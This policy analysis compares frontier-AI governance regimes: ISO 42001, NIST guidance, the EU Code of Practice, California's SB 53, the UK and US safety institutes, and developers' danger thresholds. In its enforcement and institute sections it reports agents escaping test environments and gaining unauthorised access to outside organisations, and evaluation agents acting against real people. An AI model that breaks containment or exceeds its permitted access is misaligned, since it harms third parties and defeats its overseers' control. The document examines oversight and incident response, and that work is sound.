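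Anthropic announced in January 2025 that the audit firm Schellman had certified its AI management system. Several other companies that build frontier models hold certificates for particular products. Amazon's cloud business obtained one in November 2024 for services that include Bedrock, through which customers use models from Amazon and other developers. Microsoft has one that covers its 365 Copilot assistant. A certificate for an office assistant is little evidence of how the same company handles an unreleased model.

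### Whether a certificate says anything about danger

The rival with the 20-point limit has criteria, a repeatable test, a list of controls and a manager's signature on the residual risk, so it could pass its ISO audit and still release a dangerous model.

Anthropic's history shows that ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not hold a developer to fixed danger levels. Anthropic had been certified for a little over a year when it dropped its implied promise to pause in February 2026. The standard had not required the promise and did not prevent Anthropic from removing it. An auditor could ask whether Anthropic had properly approved and documented the change, which it had done publicly and at length.

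There is some evidence that organisations can have good paperwork without good results. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that reported on their AI risk management under a G7 scheme. Few systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in the real world. The organisations reported on themselves, without certification auditors, so the finding does not apply directly to ISO certificates. Still, an audit that mainly checks whether controls exist and operate could miss the same problem.

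Standards written for every kind of organisation also tend to treat AI as one business risk among many. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) introduces a draft, open for comment until December 7, that helps organisations combine AI risk with cybersecurity, privacy and supply chain risk and express it in financial, mission and reputational terms. This is sensible for a retailer with an unreliable chatbot but suits a pandemic badly, because most of the loss would fall on people unconnected to the company and so would not appear in its accounts.

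Certification still has some value, because an ISO auditor looks at internal records and can demand corrections. An audit is good at catching lapses such as Anthropic's evaluations that ran three days late, provided the schedule falls within the certificate's scope. But the company pays the auditor and proposes that scope, so the check is weaker than a regulator's inspection.

### Profiles as a source of the missing numbers

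Defenders of the standards reply that numerical limits should come from profiles and sector guidance rather than a general framework, because people who know a field can set better limits for it. The OCC (2026), which supervises US national banks, has given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI in lending, payments and fraud detection, with illustrative risk tiers. NIST is preparing a profile for operators of critical infrastructure and released a concept note for it in April 2026. Both are about organisations that use AI. A bank can decide when a human must approve a loan, but it has little control over whether the underlying model could help someone make a weapon.

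The University of California, Berkeley has produced the closest thing to a frontier profile. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI and Foundation Models*, which Anthony Barrett, Jessica Newman and colleagues first published in 2023 and updated in January 2025, follows NIST's four functions and adds guidance for companies that build such models. In Map, NIST only asks an organisation to determine and document its risk tolerance, but under the Berkeley profile, the developer should also set thresholds for unacceptable risk. In Manage, the developer should check the model against those thresholds when deciding whether to proceed.

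Berkeley researchers then proposed thresholds themselves. Deepika Raman, Nada Madkour and colleagues wrote *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) to help companies keep their Seoul promise to define intolerable risks. Their recommendations cover some of the risks in eight categories: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, model autonomy, manipulation, deception, toxic content, discrimination and economic disruption. They argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds, with a margin of safety for errors in the tests and the safeguards. For example, a developer that would be worried by an uplift of 14 points might set its limit at ten to leave that margin.

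The Berkeley profile counters the claim that the science is too immature for anyone outside the companies to propose a danger level. Imperfect thresholds can still be useful if whoever sets them states the uncertainty and revises them. The profile also puts its thresholds inside NIST's own structure, which shows that the process approach and fixed levels are compatible.

The Berkeley documents are not binding, and a developer can follow the NIST framework or pass an ISO audit without reading them. A large customer or a government could change that by writing thresholds like theirs into its contracts or rules. Clause 4 of ISO/IEC 42001 already has organisations work out what customers, regulators and other interested parties require of them, so the auditor could then check the company against a limit it had not chosen for itself.

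## The EU Code of Practice and the case for duties backed by law

The EU Code of Practice doesn't set a numerical limit either, but a company that signs it has to justify its own limit to the European Commission's AI Office, which has the power to fine it. The developer that tolerates 10 points of uplift and the rival that tolerates 20 would both have to explain why that much extra help with a biological attack is acceptable.

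The argument for putting such duties into law starts with the collective action problem that Anthropic cited when it dropped its implied promise to pause. Voluntary policies also leave a gap wherever a company doesn't write one. A legal duty applies to every company that offers an advanced model in the EU, including those that promised nothing in Seoul, so a developer loses less by being careful. It can still fall behind a rival that stays out of the European market.

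Test methods change faster than a statute can be amended, so the EU AI Act gives providers of the most advanced models a short list of duties: evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Code's safety and security chapter describes one way to meet these duties. The final text, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, often requires signatories to match the state of the art, but they may use newer methods that work as well or better.

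The experts who led the drafting included Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Marta Ziosi, who has compared developer frameworks with technical standards. They called the chapter "the best framework of its kind in the world". They were judging their own work, but they published the claim with a long list of things the Commission still had to fix.

### Which models the chapter covers

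The Code has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright are for providers of general-purpose models in general, while the safety and security chapter is only for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations (FLOP), the basic sums a computer does. A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

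where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the line. Doubling both gives 2.4 × 10^25, which is over it. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also add a model that falls below the line.

A compute threshold is practical because a company can calculate the figure before training starts, without testing for anything dangerous. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated as the frontier advances. The chairs wrote the chapter assuming it would bind only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that, on some estimates, hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold, consider capabilities as well, or make the presumption quicker to contest. Otherwise, a company with a model well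 behind the frontier could face duties that the chairs designed for the leading developers.

### The biology model under the Code

If the developer of the biology model has signed the Code, it must notify the Commission that the model meets the criteria. It must also approve its Safety and Security Framework within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before release. The Framework sets out the company's systemic risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier, the people responsible, and a forecast of when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy.

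The company must then assess four risks, whatever it thinks of their likelihood:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

Unlike the EU Code, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't track manipulation as a separate danger. The Code also requires companies to look for systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

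For each risk, the company writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the result with its tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. Then it decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.

The margin can change whether a developer may release its model. Under the NIST framework, the developer with a ten-point limit added filters, measured an uplift of eight points and released its model. Suppose it thinks better elicitation could have added three points. The total of 11 is over its limit, so the developer may not proceed until it improves the filters or restricts access. The rival that measured 14 points without filters gets 17 with the same margin, which is still under its limit of 20. But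 it must justify that limit in writing, and the AI Office can reject the justification.

As written, this is the strictest stopping rule so far. Signatories commit to continue development, release or use only if they judge the risk acceptable, and the chapter has no general exception for a company whose rivals do not stop.

The company explains in a Model Report why the risk is acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. The AI Office normally receives the report by the day of release. The report also includes all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, and an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, the company usually has to update the report at least every six months. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing one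 is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The deadline for a first report on a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

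### What changed between the drafts

The Commission published drafts of the Code in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and nearly 1,000 participants commented on them. The final version came out on July 10, 2025, more than two months late.

External evaluation was one of the main points of dispute. The first draft included independent expert testing before release. Google criticised the requirement in February 2025, while many civil society groups wanted it firmer. Companies reasonably worried about leaks and delays, but if only the developer tests a model, the regulator has nothing to compare the developer's account with.

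The final text makes outside testing the default, with exceptions for models no riskier than one already assessed and for companies that searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception depends on who counts as qualified. The AI Office held a workshop on this and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

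The list of compulsory risks also changed. The first draft included large-scale discrimination, but the third moved it to a list of risks that companies only had to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this made protection of fundamental rights voluntary. The final Code keeps discrimination off the compulsory list, but companies must draw on it as an example when they search for further risks. A company that finds discrimination is a systemic risk of its model must assess that risk, though it may use criteria other than tiers if tiers don't suit it. This compromise is fairly weak for anyone worried about discrimination, because the company decides whether its model poses such a systemic risk.

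### What signing changes and who signed

Signing changes how a company shows that it has met the Act's binding duties. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code. A company that doesn't sign must explain and defend its own methods, and can expect more requests for information. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine.

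Most of the large Western developers signed all three chapters. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and Microsoft signed too. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The first public list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese developer.

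The European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it. A missing signature matters more here than it would for a voluntary pledge. Meta has not signed but still has the same legal duties as Google, and the AI Office has to check Meta's compliance without a Framework and Model Report in the agreed form.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now inspect and recall models, require safeguards, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up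 to €600 million.

The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and keeps the formal powers for cases where these aren't enough. A regulation setting out the detailed procedure for testing models and conducting fine proceedings came into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative and says the Office now expects companies to have signed the Code or to be complying in another way. The Office sent extra questions to providers of models with systemic risk. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which the Code's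 chairs had asked for.

Two incidents from the summer soon became the main test. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. In Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, described Europe's response as silence.

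The response became firmer in the autumn. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A panel of independent scientists contributed questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (November 25) says the Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result.

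It isn't clear whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that this creates a loophole for models still in internal testing, like the one that escaped. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

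The Code gives Virkkunen some support. Its signatories recognise that they should manage risk during development, before a model reaches the market, and they promise to run models in sandboxes that make escape harder. To support managing risk over a model's whole life, the drafters also cite two of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages at the front of an EU law. But a voluntary code can't extend a statute, and recitals carry less weight than a definition. If the lawyers who doubt the Act's reach are right, the Commission can ask about the escapes but may struggle to fine anyone for them.

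### California's lighter route

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, leaves more to developers. They must publish and follow a framework, but they choose its thresholds. They must explain any important change to it within 30 days and, when they release a new frontier model, publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage, and OpenAI's framework for regulators uses the same figures.

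| | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP; the fullest duties fall on developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Danger levels | The company sets them and justifies them to the AI Office | The company sets and publishes them |
| Shortest deadline for reporting an incident | Two days | 24 hours, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
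| Can the authority demand access to a model or have it withdrawn? | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

California's SB 53 has some advantages over the EU Code. Its higher compute threshold and revenue test spare small companies. The public can read the framework itself, whereas under the Code it may get only a summary. SB 53 also requires large developers to give the state government summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which partly avoids the EU's dispute over unreleased models.

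Its weakness is that a company breaks the law by breaking its own promises, which gives it a reason to promise less. For example, "we will consider uplift carefully" is harder to break than "we will not release a model that gives novices more than ten points of uplift." The EU Code reduces this problem, because a vague Framework may fall short of the state of the art that the Code requires.

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. According to Huxiu, the Illinois law explicitly covers development as well as release. Huxiu also notes that the state laws still tie most disclosure duties to deployment and cover earlier stages mainly through assessments of internal use and annual outside audits.

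The fullest defence of this approach is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report published in November by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. The report argues that if legislators act before they understand the risks, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for good evidence, serious harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose what they did. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and later laws can build on the findings.

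This is a good argument for a first law, and the authors present it as one. They write that SB 53 should not be the final chapter. Their report also leaves several practical questions for California to work out:

- which companies the law should cover
- how detailed a framework has to be
- how officials should sort through incident reports to find the ones that matter
- how to make sure that the government hears enough about serious incidents
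- what to do if AI fully automates AI research

The level of detail matters most for the "verify" half of the slogan, since officials can't check vague claims. The report also calls on California to strengthen the network of people who can evaluate models, which suggests that the state can't yet do much checking by itself. One of the report's writers has since gone to work at Anthropic, and one of its advisers at OpenAI. Those moves don't make the argument wrong, but developers have reason to like it.

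### Whether broad duties become paperwork

Critics of the European approach worry that companies will produce documents instead of improving safety, and much in the Code supports this worry. It uses the word "appropriate" repeatedly, and it requires a Framework, Model Reports, changelogs, incident reports and records that companies must keep, in some cases for ten years or more.

One of the Code's ten commitments concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission's technology department in October 2026, interprets the commitment through its wording, context and purpose, and ends with a detailed checklist. The commitment covers sensible measures, such as making sure that the executive who monitors risk doesn't also run research or product development. But a company could meet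 every item on the checklist and still release a dangerous model, just as the rival with the 20-point limit could pass its ISO audit.

Defenders can reply that the AI Office doesn't have to take the paperwork on trust. It can ask for more samples from a test and see whether the testers gave up too early, and it can run its own tests on the model. The Code also defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risk, so a tidy document that doesn't help with either falls short. There is some evidence that officials read what they receive, since the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic first supplied on the escapes did not satisfy the Office.

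How well this reply holds depends on staffing. Stan (2026) counted 36 people in the evaluation unit as enforcement began, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In June, Virkkunen said the AI safety unit had over 40 people, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Code's chairs had called for 100. If the chapter covers 5 to 15 providers, as the chairs assumed, 40 people means roughly three to eight per provider. That may be enough to read a Model Report closely, but it is few people to repeat the tests behind it. If the compute threshold brings in dozens more providers, even close reading will be difficult.

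The AI Office could best answer the objection by testing a model itself and publishing any mistakes it finds in the company's report. The enforcement steps it has made public so far are requests for information.

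## Safety institutes and the case for testing and advice without mandates

Government safety institutes have tested frontier models before release since 2024. They can't fine a developer or order it to change anything, and their supporters think this is partly why developers agree to the testing.

A company that gives an unreleased model to a regulator risks a penalty for whatever the regulator finds, but it has less to fear from a body that only gives advice. Such a body may therefore see models early, learn which protections fail, and later turn what works into a standard. Access so far has been good. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models by late April 2026, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI, its US counterpart, has completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now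 Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*, and developers sometimes supply versions with weaker safeguards so that its testers can probe them more freely. But legal powers can secure this kind of access as well as trust can. Bank supervisors can legally demand confidential records, and banks still talk to them.

Government testers may also know things that a company doesn't. The AI Security Institute has argued that state bodies can build national security information into their tests. A tester with a security clearance might know, for example, the step at which past attempts to make a biological weapon failed, and could design a test around it.

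Suppose the developer of the biology model shares it with an institute. The company measured an uplift of eight points with the filters on, which is under its limit of ten. The institute's testers find a new way around the filters and measure 13. They show the company how they did it, the company improves the filters, and a second test gives nine. The model is safer than it would have been, without a legal requirement to test it. But the institute can't stop the company from releasing the model at 13, and the rival with the 20-point limit doesn't have to share its model at all.

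### What the UK institute asks of developers

Much of the institute's advice consists of methods that developers can borrow. The AI Security Institute lists these among its publications:

- principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse (February 2025)
- papers on using safety cases to put a company's framework into practice (February 2025)
- a protocol for elicitation experiments (July 2025)
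- a study, with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, of whether the way security researchers report software flaws would also work for flaws in AI safeguards (September 2025)
- early lessons from trying to defeat the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models (July 2026)

*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on October 12, 2026, is the AI Security Institute's most direct statement of what it wants from developers. Three weeks earlier, the prime minister had promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. The post argues that AI has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk and oversee their systems, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. It therefore calls for new technical practices and controls, and invites developers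 to help create them.

The institute writes that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It plans to establish best practice with companies and other technical bodies, including its US counterpart, and this could later inform formal standards. That order is sensible while nobody knows which controls work. The plan's weakness is that formal standards may never follow. Until a standard exists and somebody requires it, a developer can skip the advice when it is short of time, such as when a rival is about to launch.

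The institute had recently learned about one of these risks from its own mistake. During a cyber evaluation, it gave AI agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents took sustained action against real people. The institute disclosed the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it then tightened internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reassessed how it designs them. By October 1, it could resume most of its testing.

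The institute published these changes for others to use, which is what its supporters say it is for. But a developer could reasonably ask whether it is safe to send a government tester a dangerous model with its safeguards turned down. A law that forced companies to share such models would make the institute's security matter even more.

### CAISI's names, agreements and guidance

The US body began as the AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). After the order on "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It published most of its work under the earlier names.

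Its mission changed when it was first renamed. The Commerce Department made it the industry's main government contact for testing and research on commercial AI. OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* attributes this role to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements with it in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

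In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed as well. SecureWorld concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part, but Meta was not among the five. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering closer oversight, possibly including clearance of new models before release. Companies may volunteer more readily when they expect a mandate otherwise, so the agreements are weak evidence that goodwill alone is enough to get models tested.

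CAISI's fullest advice on misuse is NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. "Dual-use" here means that a model has ordinary uses but could also help someone do serious harm. NIST issued a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The drafts set seven objectives for developers: to anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan how to manage that risk, guard against theft of the model, measure the risk, make sure it is under control before release, respond to misuse after release, and be appropriately open about all of this.

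This guidance is much more useful for the biology model than the general NIST framework, because it starts from a person with a harmful aim and covers the model from planning through release and beyond. The second draft added appendices on cyber misuse and on chemical and biological misuse. But the developer sets its own limit, as in the general framework.

The next document in the series, NIST AI 800-2, is about evaluation methods. Then the incidents of summer 2026 drew attention to models that do harm without anyone misusing them. In October CAISI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) groups them into five stages:

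- **Prepare:** build technical controls, and get staff and the organisation ready to respond.
- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity, and check and secure the monitors themselves.
- **Respond:** collect, keep and analyse evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity.
- **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before letting agents run again.
- **Report:** coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

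The document covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that get around its operator's rules or security measures, without instructions from the operator or an attacker. This definition excludes cases where a hacker tricks an agent into stealing data.

Advice can address the testing stage more easily than law can. Lawyers still disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. The American agencies could address that stage within about three months of the Hugging Face break-in because they didn't need to settle anyone's legal duties first. However, "notify government" is only a recommendation, whereas a company that has signed the EU Code has as little as two days to report some incidents.

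### How the two institutes' priorities differ

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the American change. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government said the new name better reflected what the team had always worked on, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said that the institute does not deal with freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the British defence think tank RUSI sees a shift at both bodies from "safety" towards "security". That shift could make it easier to test with secret information, but harder to publish the results.

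The British institute still works on a wider range of topics than CAISI. Its publications since 2025 cover how AI persuades people, whether chatbots mislead voters, why models flatter their users, and whether models would sabotage safety research. It also runs the Alignment Project, which by February 2026 had £27 million for research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. CAISI works more closely with industry and focuses more on national security. Its tasks under the US AI Action Plan include evaluating frontier models for national security risks and studying Chinese models for censorship.

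Microsoft's agreements with both bodies were announced on the same day in May. The CAISI agreement covers evaluations before release and research on capabilities and security. The British agreement also covers dangerous capabilities and safeguards, but adds research on societal resilience, meaning how well a society copes with harm from AI.

The two bodies cooperate on the subjects they share. In July 2026 they jointly tested the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. An institute can test open-weight models without the developer's permission because anyone can download them. The British institute tested two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found them about as capable at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. But tests on downloaded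 weights happen after release, when the developer can no longer take the model back.

CAISI also has competition from other federal departments. President Trump signed an executive order for a classified process to measure AI's cyber capabilities and a voluntary scheme for early government access to frontier models. In Tech Policy Press' transcript *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, a lawmaker said the order gave this work to the secretaries of the Treasury, Homeland Security and War, while CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. If several agencies test the same model, they may give its developer conflicting advice, and the developer may not know which agency speaks for the government.

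### What the international network can agree on

In 2024 the institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which has since also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, where several of the leading open-weight developers are based, is not a member.

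The network's new name fairly describes what its members have in common. They can agree on how to measure a model, but they would struggle to agree on what a developer must do, because the EU can fine a company that mishandles systemic risk while the British and American institutes can only advise. When the network met in Seoul in July 2026, it had just completed its first joint guidance, on how outside testers should run and record evaluations.

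If British and European testers get 13 points of uplift from the same model by the same method, the developer can't easily blame the method, and the EU can act on the result even though Britain can't. But agreeing on the measurement doesn't settle whether 13 points is too many. The French institute advises testers with limited resources to ask first which decision a test will inform, and what result would change it. An institute whose findings bind nobody may find it hard to say what result would change a decision.

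### The missing right of access

The British institute's dependence on goodwill was a problem from the beginning. According to Rowe in *MPs on AI*, after the institute's early trouble getting models from developers, a committee of MPs in 2024 called on the next government to name any company that had refused to provide them.

More companies have cooperated since, but in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading American companies to keep new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews (Politico, cited in Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Access returned after 17 days, but a model can go from final testing to release in about that time.

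On November 18, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of a legal right of access as one of ten gaps in British policy. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee calls the institute's work "invaluable" but points out that the institute is not a regulator. It says voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The other gaps include the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims, mandatory incident reports and any power to halt a release. The committee also wants developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm.

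The disagreement between tester and company is the most serious of these problems, because better access wouldn't solve it. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports an exchange in which a member of the House of Lords raised a possible case. The peer said the institute had found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, including flaws that could let users extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models before launch. Skilled testers often find some way around a filter, so the peer's account doesn't show that the release was reckless. That depends on how much risk remained at launch, which under the present system was for Anthropic to judge.

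The government's main answer predates the committee's report. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in April that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, by the bodies that already oversee fields such as medicine and finance. The institute's role is to gather evidence for ministers and help companies make their models more secure. Regulation at the point of use works well for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but less well for an agent that breaks out of a test, which has no point of use yet and so no obvious regulator.

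The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that Britain's safety institute should remain a technical body and not become a regulator. Parliament could still give it the right to demand models for testing, and give another body the power to block releases. The paper cites media reports that the government was drafting a bill to make companies' voluntary commitments binding, but in November 2026 the committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

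A right of access would also have limits. The committee acknowledges that companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might respond by launching there late. Nor would a British law stop the White House from asking for another delay. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the institute rely less on early access and do more to help private testing firms become trusted providers. This would give the institute useful work during the next dispute, but the firms would also need access to the models.

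The first gap the committee lists is that Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. The MPs want the government to make that decision and answer to Parliament for it. Without that decision, an institute with full legal access could measure 13 points of uplift but could compare the result only with the company's own limit.

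## How the capability thresholds differ

Developers' capability thresholds are hard to compare because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe dangerous capabilities in different ways. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a High and a Critical level for each danger it tracks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has critical levels and, for some dangers, lower "tracked" levels.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
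|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Lower: "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. Upper: "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" behind novel weapons | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. Critical: help an expert make "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or make a biological threat with no human help | Uplift for "low to medium resourced actors" that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
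| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Critical: exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal | "Sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add severe expected harm |
| Automated AI research | "Double the rate of progress", or replace all its researchers | High: like giving each researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a new model generation in "1/5th the wall-clock time", or "a superhuman research-scientist agent" | "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates", or full automation of research teams |
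| Loss of control | Heavily used systems with "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge" | No threshold, only research | Tracked level: Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" |

None of the other documents sets a level for any of these four dangers. The EU Code, California's SB 53 and NIST's draft guidance on misuse have the developer set one, while the general NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 ask only for risk criteria. Automated AI research is not among the four risks that the EU Code requires developers to consider, although such research could lead to one of them.

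OpenAI, Anthropic and California law also mean different amounts of harm by "severe" and "catastrophic". OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most extreme harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A chemical attack that killed 200 people would exceed California's threshold of 50 deaths but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

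### Biology: the actor, the weapon and the baseline

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Weapon | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with basic relevant technical training | Known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | A novel agent as dangerous as those in the top US risk class; working alone, also a regulated one | None stated |
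| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | Weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | None stated |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | A new agent that could do as much harm as COVID-19, or more | Best AI models of 2023 |
| Google, critical level | People with low to medium resources | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, with severe harm | No generative AI |
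| Google, tracked level | The same people | The same weapons, with significant but not severe harm | No generative AI |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds look similar, but OpenAI's concerns making a weapon, while Anthropic's concerns both making or obtaining one and deploying it. A model that could help a novice make a weapon but not deploy it might therefore reach OpenAI's High level and stay below Anthropic's threshold.

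OpenAI's upper threshold depends on whether a model lets an expert develop something new. Anthropic's depends on whether a capable team could, with the model's help, do without a world-leading specialist, of whom Anthropic thinks there might be a few hundred. A model that made those specialists much more productive but couldn't replace them would come closer to OpenAI's threshold than to Anthropic's.

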